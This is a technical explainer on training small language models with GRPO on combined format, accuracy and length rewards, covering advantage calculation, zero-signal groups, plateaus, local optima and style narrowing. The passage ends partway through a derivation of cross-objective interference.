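# Training small language models on several rewards: format, accuracy and local optima

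## How is a small language model trained on several rewards at once?

Developers often finish training a small language model (here, roughly 0.5 to 8 billion parameters) with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores each answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Kyars, in *What is RLVR?*, calls this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards when the score comes from something checkable, such as a mathematical result, a piece of code or a formal proof.

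Many training runs for small language models combine several rewards, typically one for a correct final answer, another for following the requested format, and sometimes a third for keeping the answer short. The easy rewards tend to reach their maximum early, and accuracy then often stalls or falls.

Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) explain in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* that developers of software agents and of AI on local devices turn to models under 8 billion parameters because these models respond faster, use less energy and cost less to run. A small laboratory can also train them. The team trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on a single machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

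### A school problem and its checker

A short script by Brown (2025), in *Granular Format Rewards for Eliciting Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Small Language Models*, contains nearly every part of the method. It trains Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba with 1.5 billion parameters. The model is instruction-tuned, which means it has already been trained to follow requests, whereas a base model has learned only to continue text. The questions come from GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems with about 7,500 for training. Each question comes with the same instruction to write the working between one pair of tags and the final answer between another.

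Brown's answer extractor, the program that finds the final answer in the model's text, takes the text after the last opening answer tag, up to the closing tag, trims the spaces and compares the result with the reference character by character. If the right answer is 18, the model earns the reward for writing "18" between the tags, but not for "18 apples". It also earns nothing for a page of correct working that ends "so the answer is 18" but has no tags, because the extractor then returns the whole page, which doesn't match "18".

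The format reward is needed because the checker has to be able to find the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described its reasoning models, notes that simple rules can reliably verify a final answer in mathematics if it appears in a fixed place, such as a box. The paper adds that putting tags around the reasoning makes it easier for people to inspect. Small models do need this reward. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Instruct models on a task that required them to write calls to outside tools in a set layout. Before any reinforcement learning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got the layout right in 4.74% of cases and the 3-billion-parameter model in 58.37%.

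### From a score to a change in the model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. For a question $q$, it gives every possible answer $o$ a probability $\pi_\theta(o \mid q)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. This is the product of the probabilities of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer, given the tokens before it. A rollout is one complete answer drawn from this distribution, and Brown's script draws 16 rollouts for each question.

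The checker itself gives the algorithm no slope to climb. It returns a number, and nobody can differentiate a string comparison with respect to the parameters of a neural network. Policy gradient methods differentiate the probability of the answer instead. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, reduces the whole family to one line, which in the notation used here reads

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q).$$

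The gradient on the right is the direction in parameter space that makes the answer $o$ more probable. The advantage $A$ sets the sign and size of the step, so a positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

Setting $A$ by comparing a rollout's reward with what the policy usually receives on that question works better than using the raw reward, which is noisier. On an easy question almost every rollout receives some reward, so with the raw reward the algorithm would make all of them more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), makes the comparison using a learned value function, which predicts the reward to come. This takes a lot of memory and compute for language models. According to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the value function is typically another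 model about the same size as the policy, and it is hard to train when only the last token of an answer receives a score.

That paper's substitute is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The trainer samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same question, scores them $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and lets the group be its own yardstick:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

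Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the advantages unchanged, because the mean and the standard deviation grow by the same factor. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so if a rollout has flawless arithmetic but lacks a closing tag, the advantage does not show which tokens raised or lowered the reward. The two effects are separated only gradually, through comparison with other rollouts over many questions.

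### Two restraints: clipping and the KL penalty

Generating rollouts is the slow part of training, which makes it tempting to squeeze several updates out of one batch. After the first update, though, the current policy is no longer the one that wrote the rollouts. GRPO takes over from PPO a device for this. Write $\rho_i = \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q) / \pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)$ for the factor by which the probability of rollout $i$ has changed since sampling. The trainer then maximises

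$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The clip function cuts $\rho_i$ off at the two limits. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a good rollout stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20%, and a bad one once its probability has fallen by 20%. Because of the minimum, the limit applies only to movement in the profitable direction; if an update has made a bad rollout more probable, the objective still counts the full loss. (*DeepSeekMath* applies the same rule to each token separately and averages over the rollout.)

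Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each. Scores were scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82 on average. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, which was negative because of a single task.

Those were not language models, and in current practice the clip may have little or no effect. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training library, notes that the clipped objective reduces to the plain one when the trainer makes one update per batch, which is the library's default. *DeepSeek-R1* reports splitting 8,192 rollouts into 16 portions and updating on each in turn, so the policy changes between the first portion and the last. But for the final model's first reinforcement-learning stage, the paper gives $\varepsilon = 10$, which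 lets a probability grow elevenfold before the clip applies.

The other restraint is the last term of the objective, which penalizes the policy for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of an earlier model, normally the one from which training began. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved. Trainers estimate it token by token as $x - \log x - 1$, where $x$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The estimate is zero when the two models give the token the same probability. If training has doubled a token's probability from 0.25 to 0.5, then $x = 0.5$ and the estimate is about 0.19.

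The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and its value varies widely. It was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, which also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. Hugging Face now sets it to 0 by default and describes leaving the term out as common practice. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) drops the term to encourage exploration. Two papers that both report using "GRPO" may therefore differ on whether they penalize drift at all.

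### Several rewards, one number

The experiments below mostly use three kinds of reward. A response gets an accuracy reward if a program marks its final answer correct, and a format reward if it follows the required layout, whatever its content. A length reward favours short responses. In the mathematics experiments of Liu and colleagues, it was 1 for responses of at most 4,000 tokens and 0 for longer ones.

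The update rule needs a single number per rollout, and the usual way to get one is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 R_1 + w_2 R_2 + \dots + w_n R_n.$$

Combining several rewards into one number is called scalarisation. *DeepSeek-R1* adds accuracy and format with equal weight. Brown uses five reward functions: 2.0 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an answer that is a whole number, 0.5 for passing a loose format check, 0.5 for passing a strict one, and up to 0.5 for the individual tags. A perfect rollout earns 4.0, and a correctly formatted rollout whose answer is a wrong whole number earns 2.0, half the maximum. Brown keeps the functions separate so that each can be logged, and remarks that merging them should not change the training. This is correct for GRPO, which uses only the total.

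There are other ways to combine several rewards into one number. In *LANG* (2026), on reasoning in several languages, a rollout earns 1 only if the language, the format and the answer are all right, and 0 otherwise. This prevents a rollout from earning reward for format alone, but a rollout with one missing tag scores the same as one that gets everything wrong. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses correctness as its only reward. The weighted sum remains the standard choice, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that it is hard to avoid because a single scalar can represent correctness, format and other aims together only after someone has combined them into such a sum.

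*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) writes the original problem, before the rewards are summed, as several maximisation problems that share one policy. In general, no policy is best on all of them. The best achievable policies lie on the Pareto frontier, where no objective can improve without another getting worse. Different weights lead to different points on that frontier. *SURF* (2026) adjusts the weights to cover the frontier evenly, on the view that users often want a set of policies with different trade-offs. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) plots such frontiers for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO for accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

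Fixed weights cannot reach every point, however. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) repeats a well-known warning that any fixed set of linear weights can miss Pareto-optimal policies where the frontier bends inward. Invented numbers make this plain. Suppose training could reach just three policies. One has 80% accuracy and 40% format compliance, another has 40% and 80%, and a balanced one has 55% on both. The balanced policy is on the frontier, for neither rival beats it on both counts. But if the weights add up to 1 it always scores 55, while the better of the two lopsided policies always scores at least 60. No choice of weights selects it. (A policy that tossed a coin between the lopsided two would average 60% on both and beat the balanced one, so the warning has less force if a single network can learn to mix its behaviour in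 that way.)

### A group of four, worked through

This example has one question, four rollouts and two binary rewards. The format reward requires both pairs of tags, but the extractor needs only the answer pair, so a rollout can be correct and still fail on format. The table shows the rollouts' advantages when the two rewards are weighted equally and when accuracy counts double.

| Rollout | Accuracy | Format | Total, equal weights | Advantage | Total, accuracy doubled | Advantage |
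|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 | 3 | +1.34 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.34 |

With equal weights, the mean is 1, the deviations from it are 1, 0, 0 and −1, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/4} \approx 0.71$. Dividing the deviations by the standard deviation gives the first column of advantages. (Some implementations divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$ inside the square root, as Liu and colleagues appear to do in their worked figures; the nonzero advantages then shrink to ±1.22.) Rollout 2 solved the problem and rollout 3 did not, yet both get an advantage of zero because equal weights reward layout as much as accuracy. Doubling the accuracy weight makes the update favour rollout 2, which has the correct answer but an untidy layout, over rollout 3.

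If all four rollouts are correct and correctly formatted, every total is 2. Every deviation from the mean is then 0, and so is the standard deviation, so the formula gives 0/0. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) does, so every advantage is 0. The same happens when all four rollouts fail on both accuracy and format. Such a zero-variance group takes as much computing time as any other but gives no reward signal. Only the KL penalty, if there is one, still acts on the model.

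These groups are common. If a policy solves a question with probability $p$ and accuracy is the only reward, all $G$ rollouts receive the same reward with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a question the policy solves 90% of the time, this probability is 66% with four rollouts and 19% with sixteen. For a question it solves 2% of the time, all sixteen rollouts are wrong 72% of the time. Hugging Face's library logs the share of samples in zero-variance groups for this reason. *Reasoning Curriculum* keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect rollout.

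Format failures can also leave a model with no reward signal to learn from. One user who tried Brown's script on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote that the model would not format its answers and earned zero reward on each of about 30 steps; a 3-billion-parameter model did better. This is one anecdote from a short run, but a model cannot learn from its rewards while every total is zero.

Larger groups should therefore help, and sometimes they do. Ghosh and colleagues trained three models on GSM8K with groups of 4 and of 16, using two random seeds, and tested them on other mathematics problems. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model, a Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, rose from 70.8% on Math-500 to 73.2% with groups of 4 and 75.7% with groups of 16. But DeepSeek-7B improved more with the smaller groups on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, rising from 25.6% to 40.3% with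 groups of 4 and to 30.8% with groups of 16. With only two seeds and no explanation specific to GSM-Plus, the reversal is best taken as a sign that the effect of group size depends on the model.

### How to read an accuracy figure

A finished model's score depends on how the evaluator draws answers from it. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so each question gets the same answer every time, apart from numerical noise. Sampled decoding draws tokens at random from the policy's distribution, usually after adjusting it with a temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and lower values concentrate it on the most likely tokens. Training rollouts have to be sampled, because sixteen greedy answers would be identical and the group would have no variance. *DeepSeek-R1* sampled its rollouts at temperature 1. Liu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6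 for their final mathematics tests, drew 16 answers per question and reported the average share that was correct.

That average estimates pass@1, the probability that one sampled answer is right. Its generalisation, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing $n \ge k$ samples per problem, counting the $c$ correct ones and averaging over problems

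$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ without replacement are all wrong. With one correct answer among four samples, pass@2 is $1 - 3/6 = 0.5$. The shortcut $1-(1-\hat p)^k$, with $\hat p = 1/4$, gives 0.44 and is too low on average. The best sampling temperature also depends on $k$. For a model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied answers help more when $k$ is larger.

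A single training run can therefore improve one measure without improving another. *DeepSeekMath* compared its 7-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder benchmark. Training raised the accuracy of a majority vote over $K$ samples but did not improve pass@K. The paper interprets this to mean that reinforcement learning made correct answers more frequent when the model could already produce them, and added little basic ability.

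Pass@1 and pass@5 can move in opposite directions. When Ghosh and colleagues trained DeepSeek-7B on multiple-choice science questions with groups of 16, its pass@1 on the science and engineering part of the MMLU benchmark rose from 40.1% to 41.6%, while its pass@5 fell from 68.8% to 63.6%. The trained model repeated itself more. It is unclear how much the drop in pass@5 matters, since part of what the model lost may have been lucky guesses. With four options per question, blind guessing would reach a pass@5 of 76%.

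## Why does a small model learn the easy reward first and then stop improving?

A reward can affect a GRPO update only when some rollouts for a question earn it and others don't. How often that happens depends on how often the model already succeeds. A small instruction-tuned model usually gets the format right on some attempts from the start, but it may never answer a hard problem correctly. This difference explains much of the model's apparent preference for the easy reward.

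### How often a group carries a signal

For a reward of 0 or 1 that each rollout earns with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group, one that contains both rewards, is one minus the chance of a zero-variance group:

$$S = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 23% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |

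The formula is symmetric, so a success rate of 98% gives as few mixed groups as one of 2%.

Suppose that on every question a model gets the layout right in 44% of its rollouts and the answer right in 2%, and that the two are independent. With groups of eight, the rollouts differ only in layout in about 84% of groups, and they differ in correctness in only 15%. The early updates therefore mostly teach layout. Once format compliance reaches 98%, layout varies in only 15% of groups. If accuracy is still 2%, the rollouts in 72% of groups vary in neither layout nor correctness, up from 1% at the start. The reward curve flattens, although the model has not improved at mathematics.

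Putting the average accuracy into the formula gives an upper limit on the share of mixed groups, because $S$ is concave in $p$. A model with 23% accuracy gets mixed groups 88% of the time if all questions are equally hard for it, but it gets none if it always solves 23% of the questions and never solves the rest.

GRPO gives a rare correct answer a lot of weight. If eight rollouts have the same layout and only one is correct, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the correct one an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38 each. But rare layout failures are weighted in the same way. If all eight answers are wrong and one lacks a tag, that rollout gets −2.65 and the seven well-formatted wrong answers get +0.38 each, so the update makes them more likely. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that an objective near its ceiling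 can still have substantial influence on the update as long as its rewards vary within groups.

At a success rate of 2%, 64 rollouts contain 1.3 correct answers on average, regardless of group size. Splitting them into eight groups of eight, each on a different question, produces an average of 1.2 groups with both correct and incorrect answers, compared with 0.7 for a single group of 64. When successes are rare, it helps to sample more rollouts in total or to use questions the model answers correctly more often.

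### The easy reward is not always the format reward

By this reasoning, the reward that varies most among the model's own rollouts should improve first, and that may not be the format reward. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to call software tools. In their GRPO run with equal weights, the correctness reward rose sharply and levelled off around steps 25 to 30. The format reward stayed near zero during that rise and began to climb only afterwards.

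Two features of the task explain the reversed order. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the smaller model seldom earned it. At the 4.74% compliance that Liu and colleagues measured on this kind of task, only 32% of groups of eight contain both compliant and noncompliant responses. The correctness reward was graded from −3 to 3, which let partly correct calls score differently from entirely wrong ones. Its range was also six times as wide, so it dominated the sum even with equal weights.

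A reward whose values have become uniform isn't necessarily well learned, although He and colleagues describe it that way, because rollouts also score alike when a model has settled at a mediocre level. After this training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 32.55% on BFCL-v4, a separate tool-calling benchmark, compared with 31.25% before it. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that when the standard deviation of the reward on a prompt is small, the expected gradient for that prompt is close to zero, whether the average reward is good or bad. The result also holds for PPO. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient of the whole batch, don't help much, because prompts with little variation still contribute almost nothing compared with the others.

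### Four meanings of "local optimum"

Researchers and hobbyists often explain a flat accuracy curve by saying the model is stuck in a local optimum. Strictly, a local optimum is a policy that no small change improves. People also use the phrase for a plateau where all rollouts score the same, a policy so narrow that it no longer samples anything better, and a collapse after early gains. These problems have different remedies. A simple case shows which of them can happen even under ideal conditions.

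The case has one question, a finite list of possible answers and a separate adjustable number, or logit, $\theta(a)$ for each answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $\pi(a) = e^{\theta(a)} / \sum_b e^{\theta(b)}$. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, start from the gradient of the expected reward with respect to each logit,

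$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial \theta(a)} = \pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward under the current policy. At a stationary point this must be zero for every answer. A softmax with finite logits never makes a probability exactly zero, so every answer would have to earn exactly the average. If the answers earn different rewards, that is impossible, and there is no stationary point anywhere. Mei and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and a suitable step size, the policy converges to the best answer. Its shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of updates, though the constant in front can be enormous.

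So a true local optimum cannot occur here, but a plateau can, because the factor $\pi(a)$ makes the logits of rare answers change slowly. Suppose a small model can give three answers: correct with the right layout (reward 2), wrong with the right layout (reward 1), and wrong without it (reward 0). If their probabilities are 2%, 40% and 58%, the average reward is 0.44. The logit of the correct answer rises at a rate of 0.02 × 1.56 ≈ 0.03, while that of the wrong answer with the right layout rises at 0.40 × 0.56 ≈ 0.22, about seven times as fast. Suppose the probabilities later reach 3%, 96% and 1%. The reward for the wrong answer with the right layout is now slightly below average, so its logit has begun to fall, but the correct answer's logit still rises at only about 0.03.

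Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call the mechanism self-trapping. Answers that are worse than the dominant one pull the average reward down, so the dominant answer gets a positive advantage, and since it is common its logit grows at almost full speed. For three answers with rewards $r_1 > r_2 > r_3$ and a policy concentrated on the middle one, the best answer gains on the dominant answer only if

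$$\frac{\pi(1)}{\pi(3)} \ge \frac{r_2 - r_3}{2\,(r_1 - r_2)}.$$

With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, correct rollouts must be at least half as common as untidy ones. Raising the reward for correctness relative to the reward for layout lowers this threshold.

A policy that favours a suboptimal answer can take a very long time to move away from it. Mei and colleagues ran exact gradient updates on three answers with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the answers started with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy came close to the optimum within 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy first moved towards the answer worth 0.9 and needed more than 7,000 updates to get away. According to *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), the time can grow exponentially or faster in problems with many states.

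Those calculations use the exact gradient, but language-model training has to estimate it from sampled answers. If correct answers have a probability of 0.01%, following the exact gradient would still make them slightly more likely, but 99.9% of groups of eight samples contain none. A policy too narrow to sample anything better can therefore stay stuck permanently in practice, even though it would eventually improve under the exact gradient.

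A fall in the expected reward, by contrast, cannot happen in the simple case, since a small enough step along the exact gradient always raises it. When total reward collapses, the cause must lie in something the case leaves out, such as sampling noise, large steps or shared parameters. (The probability of the best answer can fall while total reward rises, as it did at the start of the 7,000-update run. The next section takes this up.)

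### Shared parameters bring back true traps

A language model uses the same parameters to answer every question instead of having a separate logit for each answer, so the guarantee no longer holds. In a made-up example with one parameter, three answers have logits $-\theta$, 0 and $\theta$ and rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5. At $\theta = 2$, the third answer has a probability of 87% and the expected reward is 0.45. Gradient ascent increases $\theta$, and the expected reward rises towards 0.5. To reach the answer worth 1, $\theta$ would have to fall, and the expected reward would first drop to about 0.42. Gradient ascent doesn't cross that dip, even with an exact gradient and unlimited steps.

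*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) shows that, when a policy learns from logged data and its logits are linear functions of shared features, the number of local maxima can grow exponentially with the number of available actions, even with one context and noiseless rewards. Mei and colleagues describe another problem, which can occur without shared parameters. If a situation never occurs in training, the gradient with respect to its logits is zero, so the policy there can stay as bad as it was at the start.

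Language models can therefore reach true local optima, but a given stalled run has not necessarily reached one. The measurements below help distinguish the cases. Entropy here means how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

| Situation | Groups with mixed accuracy | Entropy | Pass@k | Effect of many more rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True stationary point | Common | High or low | Can be well above pass@1 | The averaged gradient stays near zero |
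| Plateau without signal | Rare | Often still high | Rises at large k if the model can reach the answer at all | Progress restarts |
| Policy too narrow | Rare | Low | Close to pass@1 and below the starting model's | Little; an earlier checkpoint or a higher temperature finds more |
| Collapse | Varies | Often shifts abruptly | Pass@1 falls well below its own peak | Little; an earlier checkpoint scores better |

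The share of mixed groups is useful only if the trainer computes it separately for accuracy. Hugging Face's library logs zero-variance groups for the total reward, so a run looks healthy when every answer is wrong but the layout still varies. Entropy can also be misleading, because a model can word its wrong answers in many ways.

### Stalled runs with Qwen2.5

In an appendix to *COPO*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the clearest reports of small models failing to get started. They trained the models with GRPO on DAPO-MATH-17k, a collection of math problems, and asked them to end each response with a line consisting of "Answer:" and the result. A response earned a reward of 0 if the extractor found no answer, 0.1 if it found a wrong one and 1 if it found the right one.

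The base models Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B stayed below an average reward of 0.1 after 300 steps, with no upward trend. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct reached stable formatting within 40 steps and then stopped improving. It failed to sample correct answers, so most prompts gave zero advantage.

The instruction-tuned run fits a plateau without signal. Once every rollout has the required last line and a wrong answer, every reward is 0.1 and the group provides no learning signal, however large the reward for accuracy. The choice of weights is probably not the cause. By the threshold formula above, rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0 are far more favourable to correctness than 2, 1 and 0, since correct rollouts need to be only one eighteenth as common as unformatted ones.

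The base models are harder to explain. Rescaling the rewards leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, so a group of zeros and 0.1s counts as much as one of zeros and ones. The small size of the 0.1 layout reward therefore doesn't explain the result. Han and colleagues attribute it to the models' inability to follow instructions. The models may hardly ever have produced the required line, or they may have produced it occasionally without the updates making it more common. A reward curve below 0.1 is compatible with both explanations. The share of groups with differing rewards at the start of training would distinguish them.

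Han and colleagues also found that many prompts gave no training signal in a run that otherwise worked. After 60 steps of GRPO on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with a reward for correctness only and six rollouts per prompt, all six answers were wrong on 56% of the prompts. When they gave these all-wrong groups an advantage based on how other prompts in the batch had scored, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 55.83% to 58.88%. This is some evidence that the ordinary run lacked signal and had not reached a true stationary point, although the results appear to come from single runs.

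By contrast, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy with plain GRPO rose quickly and then declined in the later part of a run of about 60 steps. Correctness was the only reward, so competition from an easier reward cannot have caused the decline.

### Narrowing to one format without a format reward

Outsiders don't know what Qwen models saw in pretraining, which is a problem for published work on them. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided it in *Echo Chamber* by pretraining models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch. The training data included up to three collections of solved problems, each with a recognisable style. Solutions in TinyGSM are Python functions, those in OpenMathInstruct1 put code between special tags, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 use ordinary language. The team then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K questions, mostly with PPO, and rewarded only correct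 answers.

Within the first pass over the questions, a 150-million-parameter model trained on all three collections came to write almost only TinyGSM-style code. Accuracy improved most during this shift. Majority-vote accuracy over 64 samples rose by about 5%, while pass@64 fell slightly towards the end. With a KL penalty ten times as strong, the model kept some answers in ordinary language, reached similar pass@1 accuracy and held its pass@64 steady, so the narrowing at the lower penalty reduced variety without improving accuracy.

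Models usually ended up using the answer style that was most accurate before reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues found an exception when they pretrained two 150-million-parameter models on TinyGSM and repeated copies of OpenMathInstruct1. With four copies, 62% of the model's initial answers followed the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% the TinyGSM style, but reinforcement learning moved it to the TinyGSM style. With eight copies, the initial proportions were similar and TinyGSM-style answers were again more accurate, but the model settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 style. Its accuracy fell near the end of training and finished below the four-copy model's.

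This is an early stage of a policy becoming too narrow. The better style appeared in many samples at the start, and training removed it. Self-trapping may be part of the explanation, but the simple theory is incomplete because the parameters that produce one style also affect the other.

GRPO also converged on one style, but less stably. Accuracy often collapsed briefly and then recovered. In one run, accuracy collapsed as the model switched from ordinary language to TinyGSM code and began to recover once the switch was complete. The model with eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 did not recover. The recovering run would have looked like a failure if it had been stopped at its low point, so training has to continue past a collapse to show whether it is temporary.

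A model's style can narrow without reducing the number of problems it can solve. On recent problems from AIME, a hard math competition, the 1-billion-parameter models trained on GSM8K hardly improved in pass@1, but their pass@64 went up. For the model pretrained on TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2, pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 33.4% to 43.6%.

### Total reward and accuracy only partly agree

When a model is trained on several rewards, the total can rise or stay flat for different reasons. Ghosh and colleagues trained on GSM8K with 2.0 points for a correct answer and up to 1.7 for other items, such as tags, a non-empty reasoning block and the presence of a number, so a complete but wrong answer could earn 46% of the maximum. In their runs, with two seeds each, DeepSeek-7B earned the highest reward, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was the most accurate.

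A likely reason is that the smaller model's answers were too long. They averaged roughly 450 to 500 tokens, close to the limit of 512, compared with 150 to 180 for the other models. Many probably ended before the closing tags. This model also rarely wrote well-formed reasoning tags in the coding experiments.

Most of the improvement on GSM8K came within about 500 steps. After that, the reward still varied between rollouts relative to its mean, so comparing rollouts within a group still provided some training signal. But the formatting rewards could have caused that variation, so the model may have had too little signal about correctness.

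On science questions from the ARC dataset, the models ranked in the same order by reward and by accuracy, but training reward rose substantially while accuracy changed only modestly. On other multiple-choice benchmarks, the trained models beat their starting versions in 39% of comparisons, compared with about 80% in mathematics. DeepSeek-7B again showed signs of narrowing. After training with groups of 16, its pass@1 on a selection of reasoning puzzles from BigBench Hard was almost unchanged at 30.83%, but its pass@5 fell from 60.70% to 53.35%. Some of that drop may reflect fewer lucky guesses, as with the multiple-choice results described earlier.

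Ghosh and colleagues attribute the diminishing returns from larger groups to the reward saturating early in the 4- and 7-billion-parameter models. The signal formula makes this plausible. When the success rate on a question is near one half, groups of four already contain both right and wrong answers 88% of the time, so larger groups can add little. When the success rate is 2%, larger groups raise that share from 8% to 28%. But without success rates for individual questions, the explanation is a guess, and it doesn't account for why DeepSeek-7B did better with small groups on GSM-Plus.

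### What do instruction tuning and size contribute?

Han and colleagues' two half-billion-parameter models give the most direct comparison of a base model with its instruction-tuned version, because both were trained with the same reward and problem set. The tuned model learned the format within 40 steps, while the base model had not learned it after 300. The 3-billion-parameter base model also failed, though it was six times as large as the tuned model. On this evidence, instruction tuning provides a starting policy that earns the format reward often enough to learn from it.

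Instruction tuning isn't the only way to get successful samples. Zhao and colleagues' models had no separate instruction-tuning stage, and they learned from a correctness reward alone. Their pretraining data contained many solved word problems, and the evaluation program could read each of the three styles. Learning depends on whether successful samples turn up, whichever stage of training made them possible.

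It is less certain what a model loses in instruction tuning. It may lose variety, so that reinforcement learning has fewer alternative ways of answering to draw on. The eight-copy model is some evidence for this, since extra exposure to one style led the run to a worse outcome. But in the same work, among 150-million-parameter models whose only solved problems came from TinyGSM, those that had seen more copies of it reached higher pass@1 and pass@64 after reinforcement learning. The one with eight copies got 60% on GSM8K. Repetition seems to help when the repeated style suits the model. Comparing pass@k at large $k$ for a base model and its tuned version, before any reinforcement learning, would measure the loss directly, but Han and colleagues give only reward curves for their pair.

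The effect of size is hard to separate from other differences between models. Ghosh and colleagues' three models came from different families and had different training histories, and the smallest was the most accurate on GSM8K. Han and colleagues also found a smaller model scoring higher than larger ones, on MATH-500. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which Alibaba had tuned for mathematics, scored 66.88%, while the general-purpose models with 3 and 7 billion parameters scored 48.35% and 58%. The three models ranked in the same order after GRPO.

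Zhao and colleagues varied model size while holding the pretraining data constant. After pretraining on all three collections, the 150-million-parameter model converged on TinyGSM-style code and the 1-billion-parameter model on ordinary language. Ordinary language was the larger model's rarest style at the start, and TinyGSM-style code was more accurate, yet the larger model ended with higher accuracy than the smaller one. Size by itself can therefore change which behaviour reinforcement learning amplifies. However, both models were at or below the lower end of the size range considered here and were trained with a single reward, so the comparison doesn't show that small size causes a model to learn layout and then stall.

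The signal formula does not include the number of parameters, but model size can still affect learning. A smaller model usually solves fewer problems, which lowers $p$. It may also have less room to improve on one thing without disturbing another, because both depend on the same parameters. To separate these effects, researchers could give the larger model harder questions so that both models start with the same success rate. If the smaller model still stalled sooner, the cause would be its size rather than its starting success rate.

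## How can the total reward rise while accuracy falls?

In some runs, accuracy rises to a peak and then falls while the total reward keeps rising. This can happen even when the optimiser is working correctly, because each update makes answers with an above-average total reward more likely. If wrong answers have a higher average total than correct ones, the share of wrong answers grows.

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call this interference, meaning that one objective declines from its peak while another objective trained jointly with it improves. They derive a condition for it and measure how often it happens.

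### The covariance law

The derivation starts from an idealised update on a single question. Let $p(y)$ be the current probability of answer $y$ and $s(y)$ its combined score. The new policy $q$ maximises the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the old policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[s(y)] - \frac{1}{\eta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p),$$

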